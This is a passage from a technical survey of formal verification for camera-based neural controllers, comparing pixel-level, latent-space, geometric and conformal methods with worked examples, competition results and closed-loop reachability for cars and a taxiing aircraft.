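A bigger problem is that it's unclear which images the pixel-level runs covered. The paper describes splitting the frames into left-turn and right-turn sets and bounding each pixel, but it doesn't give the size of the bounds. This may mean that one box surrounds all the left-turn frames, running from each pixel's lowest value to its highest, and another surrounds all the right-turn frames. These boxes would be disjoint only if some pixel were brighter in every left-turn frame than in every right-turn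 frame, or the reverse, which is hard to believe because both sets include very slight bends. If the boxes overlap, the two safety properties almost certainly can't both hold, just as with overlapping latent regions. The verifier proved both, so this reading is probably wrong.

More likely, each frame had its own small box. The times could then be for one frame or for the whole set. If they are for one frame, 1,000 frames would take between 54 and 83 minutes at 3.2 to 5.0 seconds each, and the latent method would be thousands of times faster. If they are for the whole set, pixel-level verification needs only milliseconds per frame.

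The latent times in this comparison exclude failed runs, which SEVIN's tables omit, and the training of the autoencoders. The 45 proofs on altered frames took 27 seconds in total, so a single failed run that reached a one-minute limit would have taken longer than all of them together. The autoencoders were trained for 20 epochs on two A100 graphics processors. Each latent check in the table saves between 2.8 and 4.4 seconds, so if training one autoencoder took an hour, it would take roughly 800 to 1,300 checks to save that much time. SEVIN uses each autoencoder for at most ten.

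At this scale, even the program's startup time is significant. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds of overhead for α,β-CROWN on trivial networks, which is longer than any time in SEVIN's tables. The difference between half a second and four seconds doesn't matter in practice to someone checking five properties once, but it starts to matter in closed-loop proofs, which may call the verifier thousands of times.

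Speed is therefore a weak reason to choose the latent method. The better reason is that its proofs cover a different set of images from those covered by pixel-level verification.

### Pixel boxes and latent regions

Take a controller simple enough to analyse by hand: a weighted sum of 5,120 pixels, in which half the weights are 0.01 and the other half are −0.01. Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.02. The worst case raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one, which moves the output by

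5,120 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1.024.

That is about five times the width of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 that SEVIN allows on nearly straight road. To guarantee that the output moves by no more than 0.1, the pixel change would have to be less than 0.002, which is half a grey level in an ordinary 256-level image.

Brightening the whole frame by 0.02 doesn't change the output, because the positive and negative weights cancel. If each pixel instead changes independently by a random amount between −0.02 and 0.02, the output typically moves by about 0.008, and the worst case lies more than 120 standard deviations away. So a pixel-level verifier refutes the specification even though uniform brightness changes don't affect the controller's output and random noise barely does.

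The verifier is right to do so, because the box does contain the bad image. Someone able to alter the pixel values could use it to steer the car. But the image has a faint pattern that follows the signs of the controller's weights, and a working camera would practically never produce it.

Trained networks have such images too. One of the competition's benchmarks uses classifiers trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10 when each pixel may change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Ladner and colleagues report that the better of the two networks for this bound classifies 57.2 per cent of the test images correctly and is provably robust on 35.5 per cent. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 1.3 per cent. On about a fifth of the test images, therefore, the network is right but a small pixel change makes it wrong. A faster verifier would not help with those images, because the network is not robust on them.

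A pixel box also has to be so small that it covers only minor variations of a single view, because a larger box can include frames that may have no correct steering value. Suppose the lane marking moves three pixels to the left. The smallest box that contains both frames lets the pixels at the old and new positions range from dark to bright independently, so it also contains a frame with two markings and a frame with none.

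Unlike a pixel box, a latent region has few dimensions but extends a long way along them. With eight latent variables, the decoded images form a surface of at most eight dimensions in the 5,120-dimensional image space. Almost every image in a pixel box lies off that surface, including the faint pattern that makes the linear controller fail. The surface covers positions from one side of the lane to the other and bends from gentle to sharp.

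In general, neither proof implies the other. A controller could pass verification on every decoded image of a left bend and still react sharply to a few altered pixels that the decoder cannot generate. A controller that withstands any faint noise on 1,000 recorded frames could still steer the wrong way on a bend that none of them shows. However, if the latent region is so small that every decoded image lies inside one pixel box, a pixel-level proof for that box also covers the region.

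Parameshwaran and Wang compare the two methods on brightness, but a third method would have been a fairer baseline. For a recorded frame x₀, every version between 80 and 120 per cent of its original brightness has the form c·x₀, with c between 0.8 and 1.2. One linear layer can produce these images from the single input c, and a clamp at 1 handles overexposed pixels. This layer needs no training, and joining it to the controller leaves the verifier with one input instead of 5,120. Like the decoder, it changes all the pixels together. Blur can be handled in a similar way, because a mixture of a frame and its blurred copy is linear in the mixing weight.

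Pixel-level verification has to treat recorded frames one at a time, so it doesn't cover the road scenes that fall between them. The autoencoder is worth using for these scenes because nobody has a formula for how one left bend turns into another.

### Where general verifiers stand

SEVIN depends on a general verifier, and the annual competition gives a good idea of what these tools can do. Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, and each benchmark contributed at most 100 points to the final score.

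| Place | Tool | Score | Instances decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,056 | 1,776 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94 per cent of the instances, so SEVIN's choice of tool still looks sound. The surprise is second place. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, and it finished well ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years. Even the basic SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, decided 46 per cent.

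Three benchmarks join an image generator to a second network, as SEVIN does. In dist_shift, which comes from work by Wu's group, the generator shears handwritten digits and a classifier labels them. LinearizeNN combines the taxiing controller from Katz and Corso's group with its generator. In cGAN, a generator draws a car at a requested distance and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The table compares α,β-CROWN's results on these three benchmarks with its results on four with pixel inputs.

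| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist_shift | 8 | 5 min | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| cGAN | 5 | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 | 1 to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

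The competition report lists 792 inputs for dist_shift, but 784 of these are the pixels of a fixed image, which leaves eight latent variables.

α,β-CROWN decided 152 of 153 instances with a generator in front of the network, and 337 of 400 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The designers of those two benchmarks removed the images that a basic linear method can already prove and set much shorter time limits, so the gap is not clear evidence that having fewer inputs helps. On VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, the tool proved all 18 properties, although some of them let only a single pixel vary.

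The run times also show that having only five inputs doesn't guarantee a quick proof. On cGAN, α,β-CROWN's proofs took from 6 seconds to more than 40, while on CIFAR-100 they typically took 19 to 25 seconds and sometimes less than 3. It found most of the counterexamples in about half a second on cGAN and about one second on CIFAR-100. This isn't a controlled comparison, because some of the cGAN networks are far larger, with up to 68 million parameters against at most 3.8 million for CIFAR-100. SEVIN's proofs probably take only half a second largely because its frames are cropped and its steering intervals are wide.

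Having few inputs does make splitting effective. On LinearizeNN, SuperSimple decided only 15 of the 60 instances, while nine other tools gave the right answer on all of them. One of the nine, SobolBox, doesn't compute guaranteed limits. It samples the inputs, searches for the extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. This worked every time on LinearizeNN, which has four inputs, but the organisers penalised SobolBox on two of 21 instances on cGAN, which has five. Dense sampling of a small latent space is therefore useful as a check, but it doesn't prove that a property holds.

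MetaRoom shows how badly pixel boxes fit camera movement. Its images have 5,376 values, close to SEVIN's 5,120, and show indoor objects reconstructed from dense 3D scans. Its designers move a virtual camera, record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes, and give the verifier the resulting box. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 instances, but the camera movements were tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples, whereas a car drifting in its lane moves many thousands of times further.

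### Moving objects instead of pixels

MetaRoom's boxes discard the link between pixels, all of which depend on a single camera position. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, keep this link without training a decoder. They specify how each object in the image moves and compute bounds on each pixel's value as functions of that movement.

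For example, suppose a white line one pixel wide slides from the second pixel to the first in the two-pixel camera from the previous section. When the line has moved by a fraction z, the usual rule for drawing between pixels gives brightness values of z and 1 − z. These match the outputs of the earlier decoder D(z), but here they follow from geometry. The verifier therefore finds, as before, that the controller's output never changes.

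Real scenes contain several objects that move differently, so the method treats each one separately:

1. It converts a range of physical states into a range of movements. For a robot arm at an angle between 40 and 45 degrees, the image of the arm rotates by the same amount.
2. For each object, an earlier tool called DeepG finds two linear functions of the movement that enclose the value of every pixel. It starts from sampled movements and then corrects the limits until they hold over the whole range.
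3. Linear bound propagation combines the objects into a complete image.
4. The verifier carries the limits on the image through the controller and then through the law of motion, which gives the possible next states.

The third step uses the standard formula for layering images. With a background Y₀ and two objects, the second in front of the first, each pixel has the value

Y = Y₀(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + α₁Y₁(1 − α₂) + α₂Y₂,

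where Y₁ and Y₂ are the objects' own brightness values, and α₁ and α₂ are 1 where the object covers the pixel and 0 where it doesn't. All these quantities depend on the movement, so the verifier has to enclose products of uncertain numbers, and this loses some precision.

Estornell and colleagues tested controllers for CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot (a pair of linked arms) on colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, which have 30,000 values. The computed sets stayed useful for several time steps before they became loose. Computing the limits on the image alone took:

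| System | 10 × 10 pixels | 25 × 25 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 0.36 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| CartPole | 2.48 s | 4.83 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
| Acrobot | 2.34 s | 4.92 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

A hundredfold increase in pixels made the computation 7 to 36 times slower. At 100 by 100 pixels, it takes longer than any of SEVIN's proofs, which cover both the decoder and the controller and take at most 1.82 seconds. But the computation requires no training, and the same description of the scene works for every controller.

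The limits also tended to be looser at higher resolution. Estornell and colleagues point out that each resolution has its own controller, and that the one trained on the largest images may behave less predictably. The sliding line suggests another cause. If it crosses a whole pixel, the pixel's brightness rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which no straight line can follow. The best lower limit is 0 throughout, and the upper limit has to reach 1 in the middle, so the limits capture little of how brightness depends on the movement. The same physical movement crosses four times as many pixels at 100 by 100 as at 25 by 25. Cutting the range of movements into smaller pieces would help but would require more runs.

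They list SEVIN among the methods that may not enclose all the true observations, because a learned model generates the images. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own method in a milder form. Their guarantee holds for images that follow the drawing formula, and real camera images follow it only approximately. They acknowledge this, describing the method as suited to simulators and saying that the real world requires further guarantees. Their method's advantage is that people can read the formula and correct its errors, which is hard to do with a decoder's weights.

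SEVIN's track would be a hard test for the method. Someone would have to cut out the lane markings and describe how they move with the car's offset and heading. Bends also change the shape of the markings, and rotating and shifting a fixed picture cannot reproduce that. Worn paint, shadows and glare would each need their own formula. An autoencoder learns such variation from the frames if they contain it.

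### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how the images are expected to vary and on whether anyone can write that variation down.

| Expected variation | Method that fits | What the user must supply | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise or tampering on known frames | Pixel-level verification | The frames and a limit on the change per pixel | Any noticeable movement of the camera, and all other scenes |
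| Known frames made brighter, darker or blurred | A formula with one or two inputs, joined to the controller | The frames and the formula | Roads that no recorded frame shows |
| Known objects moving in a known way, above all in a simulator | Geometric transformations | A cut-out of each object and a rule that links its movement to the physical state | Changes of shape or appearance that the rule lacks |
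| A whole class of scenes that no formula describes, such as all left bends | Latent-space verification | Many labelled frames, a trained autoencoder and a latent region | Every image that the decoder cannot produce from the region |

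## What the proof says about real camera images

A camera frame practically never matches a decoded image pixel for pixel, so a latent proof strictly covers practically no real frames. The proof applies to real driving only if the controller reacts to a frame almost exactly as it reacts to the decoder's reconstruction of that frame.

### The transfer condition and its margin

Let x be a real frame, and suppose that:

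- its code E(x) lies in the latent region C;
- H(z) lies in [a, b] for every z in C;
- reconstructing x changes the action by at most e, so |F(D(E(x))) − F(x)| ≤ e.

Since E(x) lies in C, H(E(x)) lies in [a, b]. H(E(x)) is the same number as F(D(E(x))), the action on the reconstruction, and F(x) differs from it by at most e. Therefore

a − e ≤ F(x) ≤ b + e.

Showing that F(x) lies in [a, b] itself requires proving the stricter property a + e ≤ H(z) ≤ b − e. SEVIN's third performance property, for example, asks for steering values between 0.1 and 0.4. If e is 0.004, the verifier must prove that H(z) stays between 0.104 and 0.396. If e is more than 0.15, no value of H(z) can satisfy the stricter property.

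A verifier can establish the statement about H but not the other two, because those two concern real frames. A frame whose code falls outside every region gets no guarantee, however well the decoder reconstructs it. Many frames may lack a guarantee, since SEVIN's two-standard-deviation rule could discard up to six in seven.

E(x) also has to be a single code. SEVIN's encoder outputs sixteen Gaussians for each frame, so the user needs a fixed rule for choosing a code, such as taking the mean of the Gaussian with the largest weight. The user should apply the same rule when building the regions and when measuring e.

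### SEVIN's Assumption 1

Parameshwaran and Wang bound the action error in Assumption 1 by requiring the reconstruction x̂ to satisfy ‖F(x̂) − F(x)‖ ≤ ε for some ε > 0. Some such ε always exists on a finite dataset, so the assumption is useful only if ε is small. They aim for about one per cent of ‖F(x)‖, which they consider acceptable for their driving scenarios. They say ε can be measured but report no measurement for either controller.

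In the paper, only the assumption links the controller's actions on real frames to its actions on decoded ones, but the proofs of the two lemmas and Theorem 1 never use it. The paper also uses ε for the distance by which it enlarges the latent hull. That enlargement adds codes to the region but does not account for action error.

The target has two possible readings. The error could be at most one per cent of each frame's own steering value, or it could have one fixed limit for all frames, such as 0.004, which is one per cent of 0.4. They lead to different conclusions:

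| Proved for H | F(x), if the error is 1% of F(x) | F(x), if the error is at most 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| H ≤ 0 | F(x) ≤ 0 | F(x) ≤ 0.004 |
| −0.1 ≤ H ≤ 0.1 | −0.101 to 0.101 | −0.104 to 0.104 |
| 0.1 ≤ H ≤ 0.4 | 0.099 to 0.404 | 0.096 to 0.404 |

A relative error of one per cent cannot change the sign of the steering value, so both safety properties would carry over to real images without needing a margin. But no autoencoder is likely to keep the error that small on nearly straight road. For a steering value of 0.001, the error would have to stay below 0.00001, and for a value of zero, the reconstruction would have to leave the action unchanged.

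A fixed limit is more realistic, but it doesn't preserve the sign near zero. If the controller returns −0.002 on the reconstruction, it may return 0.002 on the real frame. Proving H ≤ −0.004 would give the needed margin, but that property is almost certainly false, because the left-turn region includes bends so slight that the correct steering value is closer to zero than −0.004.

The performance properties have the same difficulty at their end points. A region built from frames with steering values between 0.1 and 0.4 contains frames labelled 0.101, on which a good controller returns about 0.101, so it makes sense to extend the acceptable interval beyond the labels. One could keep the region for 0.1 to 0.4, accept any action from 0.05 to 0.45, and prove 0.054 ≤ H ≤ 0.446. For the safety properties, one could accept a steering value of up to 0.004 in the wrong direction, which is surely harmless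 in a single frame.

SEVIN's results don't include a margin, but finding one would take little compute. The user can narrow the interval by some amount m at both ends, run the verifier again, and search for the largest m that still gives a proof. Ten runs of about a second each would determine the largest m to within about 0.0002. This m is the largest action error the proof allows, and anyone with new frames could compare the errors they measure with it.

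### What held-out frames can add

The action error has to be measured. Training with a loss that includes the controller can reduce it, but a small average error on the training frames does not limit the error on any other frame.

Suppose someone checks 3,000 held-out frames, drawn independently, and finds that every code lies in the region for its steering value and every action error is at most e. If a share p of all frames violated either condition, this result would have probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent at p ≈ 0.001. So with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about one frame in 1,000 violates either condition.

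At 20 frames a second, this still allows one violation every 50 seconds. Lowering the limit to one per hour would take about 216,000 independent frames. Violations may also come in clusters. The same rate allows a second of consecutive bad frames every 17 minutes, which is probably more dangerous than isolated bad frames because the car has time to move off course.

Real frames are not independent, which weakens the result considerably. A car's camera records 3,000 frames in two and a half minutes, and each is almost identical to the one before. If 3,000 frames come from 30 separate drives, it is safer to treat them as 30 samples. If none of those drives contains a violation, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 10 per cent of drives contain one.

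The calculation also covers only the conditions that produced the test frames, so it gives no limit for rain if all the drives were dry. Those conditions include how the car was driven. SEVIN's frames come from an autopilot that keeps to its lane, but a neural controller that drifts towards the edge will receive views that the autopilot never recorded.

The latent proof does not improve the statistical limit of one in 1,000. Anyone with 3,000 labelled frames could skip the autoencoder, run the controller on them and check the actions directly. If all the actions were acceptable, the same formula would give the same limit.

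The proof is useful for cases the sample misses. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows an unusually sharp bend. A sample of 3,000 probably contains none, but the verifier checks every code in the region, including any that decode to such bends. This helps if the reconstruction is also accurate for those frames, which is an extrapolation from the sample. The extrapolation is more believable when the largest measured error is far below the margin, say 0.001 against 0.03, than when the two are nearly equal.

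### A coverage theorem for conditional VAEs

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) prove a theorem about which real images the decoder of a conditional VAE can approximate. Conditional VAEs are the kind of generator G(x, z) that Wu and colleagues used for their latent balls. These models train on pairs of images, such as a scene and the same scene under different lighting, so the code only has to describe the change.

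For a pair (x, x̃), where x̃ is the changed image, the theorem guarantees a code z that meets two limits:

- z lies within ρ = B·r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ) of the centre of the latent space, in units of the prior's spread;
- the squared error ‖G(x, z) − x̃‖², summed over all pixels, is at most d = s/q.

The constant ρ therefore sets the size of the latent ball to verify, and d measures how closely some image from that ball matches the real one. The user may choose any share q between 0 and 1, and r is the radius within which a share q of a k-dimensional standard Gaussian lies. The number s is the average squared error when the decoder reconstructs x̃ from codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. Each Kᵢ is twice the limit on the divergence in latent variable i, and B is a factor of at least 1 that grows with the largest Kᵢ.

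The proof uses the distribution over codes that the encoder assigns to the pair. The squared error averages s over this distribution. If it exceeded s/q everywhere in the ball that holds a share q of the distribution, the overall average would exceed s. So at least one code in the ball has a squared error of s/q or less. The divergence limits how far the distribution can lie from the prior's centre and how much wider than the prior it can be, and these limits give ρ.

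With perfect training, ρ shrinks to r and d to zero, though Wong and Kolter note that real VAEs may be unable to reach these limits. In practice, ρ can be large. For example, with eight latent variables, q = 0.95 and a divergence of ½ in each variable, r is 3.9, B is 1.8 and ρ is 9.8.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents the result as covering any pair that corresponds to a real change, provided the loss over the whole population is small. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it deals with one pair at a time and assumes that the loss is small for that pair. The average loss can be small even if some pairs have a large loss, so whether the loss is small for a new image again has to be tested. The theorem also assumes a Gaussian encoder, prior and decoder, so it doesn't directly apply to SEVIN's mixture prior. Even with a suitable prior, the code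 z might lie outside SEVIN's hull.

The theorem gives almost no support for balls small enough for verifiers to handle. Wu and colleagues proved robustness for radii of 0.1 to 0.5, with eight latent variables. A ball of radius 0.5 holds about one hundred-thousandth of the probability in an eight-dimensional Gaussian, so even with no divergence, the guaranteed error d would be about 100,000 times the average error. The changed images may well lie closer to the centre than the theorem can guarantee, but in Wong and Kolter's own model of blur, weather and other image corruptions on CIFAR-10, three quarters of the codes lay more than 2.7 units from the centre.

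Wong and Kolter don't rely on the theorem to set the radius either. They choose the smallest ball that contains the mean code of every held-out pair, then search it for the image closest to each real one. The average squared error per pixel was:

| Kind of change | Closest image in the ball | Random image from the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, shift and skew of digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
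| Lighting of real scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 |

Reconstruction errors of 0.005 per pixel don't give a useful bound on the action. For the linear controller of the previous section, with weights of ±0.01 on 5,120 pixels, they could move the output by up to 3.6, while the acceptable interval in SEVIN's third performance property is only 0.3 wide. This is a worst case, and real reconstruction errors rarely line up with the controller's weights.

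The theorem also gives no information about images that the decoder should not produce. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error tends to zero while the peak grows without limit. Latent codes in such a spike can't invalidate a successful proof, since the verifier has checked them too, but they can produce spurious counterexamples.

### Bounding the perception error without a decoder

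Another approach leaves out the image generator and measures errors on real frames from the start. It suits systems in which a perception network estimates a physical quantity, such as the car's position, and a separate controller acts on the estimate. The verifier then needs only the controller, the law of motion, and a limit on the estimate's error.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) obtain this limit in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* by conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one. If N past errors and a new one are equally likely to occur in any order, the new one is equally likely to take any rank by size among the N + 1. With 1,500 past errors, the new one therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 1,426th smallest of them.

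Successive frames violate the assumption about order, so the method treats a whole run as one observation. It also uses the fact that perception errors depend on the state, for instance because images blur at high speed:

1. Record many runs with the final controller, noting the true state and the network's estimate at every step.
2. Divide the possible states into regions.
3. For each region, find the largest error that each run made while inside it, and compute a conformal bound from these values.
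4. Compute the reachable sets, widening the estimate by the region's bound wherever the state lies in that region.

If the whole run may fail with a probability of 5 per cent, the regions must share that probability. With three equal shares, each bound may fail with a probability of 1.67 per cent, so the method takes the 1,476th smallest of 1,500 errors instead of the 1,426th. More regions fit the errors better but make each bound more conservative. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for good region boundaries. Its loss gives more weight to frequently visited regions and to early steps, where an error has more time to grow.

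Waite and colleagues tested the method on the underpowered car that has to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from images of 400 by 600 pixels, while the controller receives the true velocity. They simulated 4,000 runs with blurred images. Of these, 500 served to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, and the table gives the size of the largest reachable set over 90 steps:

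| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |
| A separate bound for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |

The optimised regions make the largest set half the size it is with the time-based bounds, an earlier method, but take five times as long to compute. A follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), gave the time-based method more runs for tuning. This shrank its largest set to 0.177, so the advantage of the optimised regions is smaller than it first appeared. On the 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2 per cent of cases for the seven optimised regions and in 94.2 per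 cent for the time-based method.

Geng, Waite and colleagues also verified a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 laser distance readings instead of a camera. With nine regions, the reachable sets covered 2.456 square metres and stayed 20.95 centimetres from the walls. The best time-based results were 2.469 square metres and 19.99 centimetres, so the regions hardly helped. The computation took 212.5 hours, mainly because the controller always steers fully left or fully right, and the verifier must follow both possibilities whenever the direction is uncertain. Merging similar branches, with at most 100 kept at each step, cut this to 109.4 hours without reducing the proved distance from the walls.

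The conformal method's great advantage over a latent proof is that its bounds come from the sensor's own data, so it doesn't rely on a decoder whose images might be wrong. But its guarantee is weaker, since up to one run in 20 may leave the computed sets. A 99.9 per cent guarantee, with the allowed failure probability split into seven equal shares, would need at least 6,999 runs. Each run must include the true state at every step, which is easy to record in a simulator but harder on a road.

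The guarantee also requires new runs to follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, with the same controller. The runs used to compute the bounds contained the same blur as the test runs. Waite and colleagues still present the blur as a test of unfamiliar conditions, because the perception network had not seen it in training. They leave data from other controllers, and the step from simulation to reality, for future work.

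SEVIN could adopt a varying bound, with a separate e for each latent region instead of one e for all frames. Each e would be computed from the largest action error in that region in each of many independent drives. Nearly straight road, where an error can most easily flip the sign of the steering value, might then need a much smaller margin than sharp bends. The guarantee would still be statistical, but it would apply to drives rather than individual frames.

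### Reading a latent proof

Someone who wants to know what a published proof implies for a real camera can look for the answers to a few questions:

- **Which images does it cover?** A useful answer gives the share of frames from new drives whose codes fall in the right region, much as the recall metric of Katz and Corso's group does for their generator.
- **How did anyone measure the action error?** The figure should be the largest error for each controller, on drives that played no part in training and with that controller steering.
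- **What margin did the proof keep?** The proved interval for H should be narrower than the acceptable one by at least the measured error.
- **How often may the conditions fail?** The answer should be a rate with a confidence level, based on the number of independent drives and not on the number of frames.

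## Verifying the closed loop with a learned camera

A controller can return an acceptable action on every frame and still drive the car off the road, as the overshooting controller in the first section does. Verifying a whole drive requires knowing which images the camera produces at each position. SEVIN's decoder doesn't provide this, because its latent code mixes the car's position with everything else that differs between frames.

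A perception surrogate keeps the two apart. It is a learned function g(s, z) that draws an image from the vehicle's state s and a latent z. The latent covers whatever makes two images from the same state differ, such as the light. With g in place of the camera, the loop becomes

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, F(g(sₖ, zₖ))), with zₖ anywhere in a box Z.

The network F(g(s, z)) takes only a few numbers as input, so tools for controllers that read the state directly can handle it too.

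The latent variable can take a new value at every step, so a proof covers both steady light and light that jumps from dusk to noon between two frames. The proof is therefore stronger than it needs to be, and a failure in the surrogate loop may depend on lighting changes too abrupt to occur on a real drive.

### One step of the loop

Take the toy car from the first section, whose offset s from the lane's centre changes by a at every step. On the surrogate's images, its controller picks a = −0.5s + 0.02z, with z between −1 and 1. We divide the positions into cells 0.1 metres wide and start in the cell from 0.1 to 0.2. The simplest procedure is:

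1. Bound the action over the whole cell and all z. Here a lies between −0.12 and −0.03.
2. Add the bounds on s and a, which puts the next position between −0.02 and 0.17.
3. Mark every cell that overlaps this range. There are three, from −0.1 to 0.2.
4. Repeat from each marked cell.

The true next position is 0.5s + 0.02z, which lies between 0.03 and 0.12. As before, adding the bounds ignores that a depends on s, and Cai and colleagues call the resulting error the one-step error. Rounding up to whole cells causes what they call the multi-step error, because the next step starts from everything in the marked cells.

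They have a remedy for each. Joining the law of motion to the network lets the verifier bound s + F(g(s, z)) directly, so the s terms partly cancel. Unrolling turns two or more steps into one larger network, with a separate latent for each step, and rounds only at the end. In the example, the marked cells are:

| Method | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Action and motion bounded separately | −0.1 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
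| Joined, one step at a time | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Joined, two steps at once | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| True range, without cells | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.005 to 0.08 |

With one joined step at a time, the starting cell always stays in the reachable set, because its true range of 0.03 to 0.12 overlaps the cell. The real car ends up within about 0.04 metres of the centre.

### Aircraft taxiing with a GAN

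*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, an early use of a perception surrogate, studies an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. Katz and Corso's group collected 10,000 images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing in a flight simulator and reduced each to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. The images cover positions up to 11 metres to either side of the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees from it. A neural network estimates the position p and the heading error θ from the image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

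The surrogate is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). A discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Both networks also receive the aircraft's state. Two latent variables should capture how far the aircraft has rolled along the runway, which affects how much of a centreline dash is visible.

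Most verifiers could not handle the convolutional generator, so the group trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to copy its images. They also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to generate only views between two dashes. This fault, called mode collapse, would have left every view of a dash out of the proof without any warning. Images from the edge of the latent space contained artefacts, so the group cut the range of both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8.

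The analysis divided the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For every cell, branch and bound found the smallest and largest steering angle, and interval arithmetic gave the possible next cells. This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. From starting positions within 10 metres of the centreline and headings within 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank for 16 seconds and then stopped changing. Every later state lies in that final set, so the guarantee has no time limit.

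To judge the generator, the group computed the distance from each training image to the closest image that the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one black pixel white. Recall is the share of training images whose distance is below a chosen limit. Recall clearly identified the collapsed generator, but it is computed only on training images, so it doesn't measure how well the generator covers new ones. It also measures only omissions, so a generator that could produce every possible image would have perfect recall, even though hardly any property would hold for all its images.

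A more direct check compared how the aircraft taxied with real and generated images. Its paths from nine starting positions were similar, which is encouraging, but nine runs can't rule out rare differences.

### Joining and unrolling the steps

Cai and colleagues applied their two remedies to the same aircraft. Adding the law of motion as a network layer failed in α,β-CROWN because the law contains the tangent of the steering angle, and the verifier's first rough bounds on that angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They therefore used nnenum, a tool that computes a ReLU network's outputs exactly and tracks how they depend on the inputs, and replaced the law of motion with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error.

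| | Separate bounds (baseline) | Joined, one step | Joined, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from a single cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final reachable set | 661 | 383 | 240 |

The baseline's final set is 175 per cent larger than the two-step set. The paper's conclusion gives this as a reduction of 175 per cent, which is impossible; the reduction is 64 per cent. The two-step method took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for the one-step method.

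The baseline could already prove safety on the original problem, but the extra accuracy mattered when Cai and colleagues made the problem harder. When they doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. When they used a less thoroughly trained controller, both joined methods could prove this, but the baseline could not.

Their other system is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the car's distance from that vehicle and its speed, and the controller reads a 32-by-32 image 20 times a second. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a 100-by-100 grid, with each cell covering 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

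Analysing one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe. For example, in the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speeds, a car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in one step of a twentieth of a second. If it started at the near edge of the cell, it is now in the next cell, so the method marks that whole cell as reachable. The next step can then start at the near edge of the new cell, and so on. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the marked cells extend to the obstacle, as if the car had travelled at 12 metres per second.

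Unrolling reduces the number of roundings. Cai and colleagues proved 384 cells safe when they unrolled two steps at once, and 2,669 when they unrolled three. Simulations showed a collision in 3,463 other cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more steps made the network too large to analyse in a practical time.

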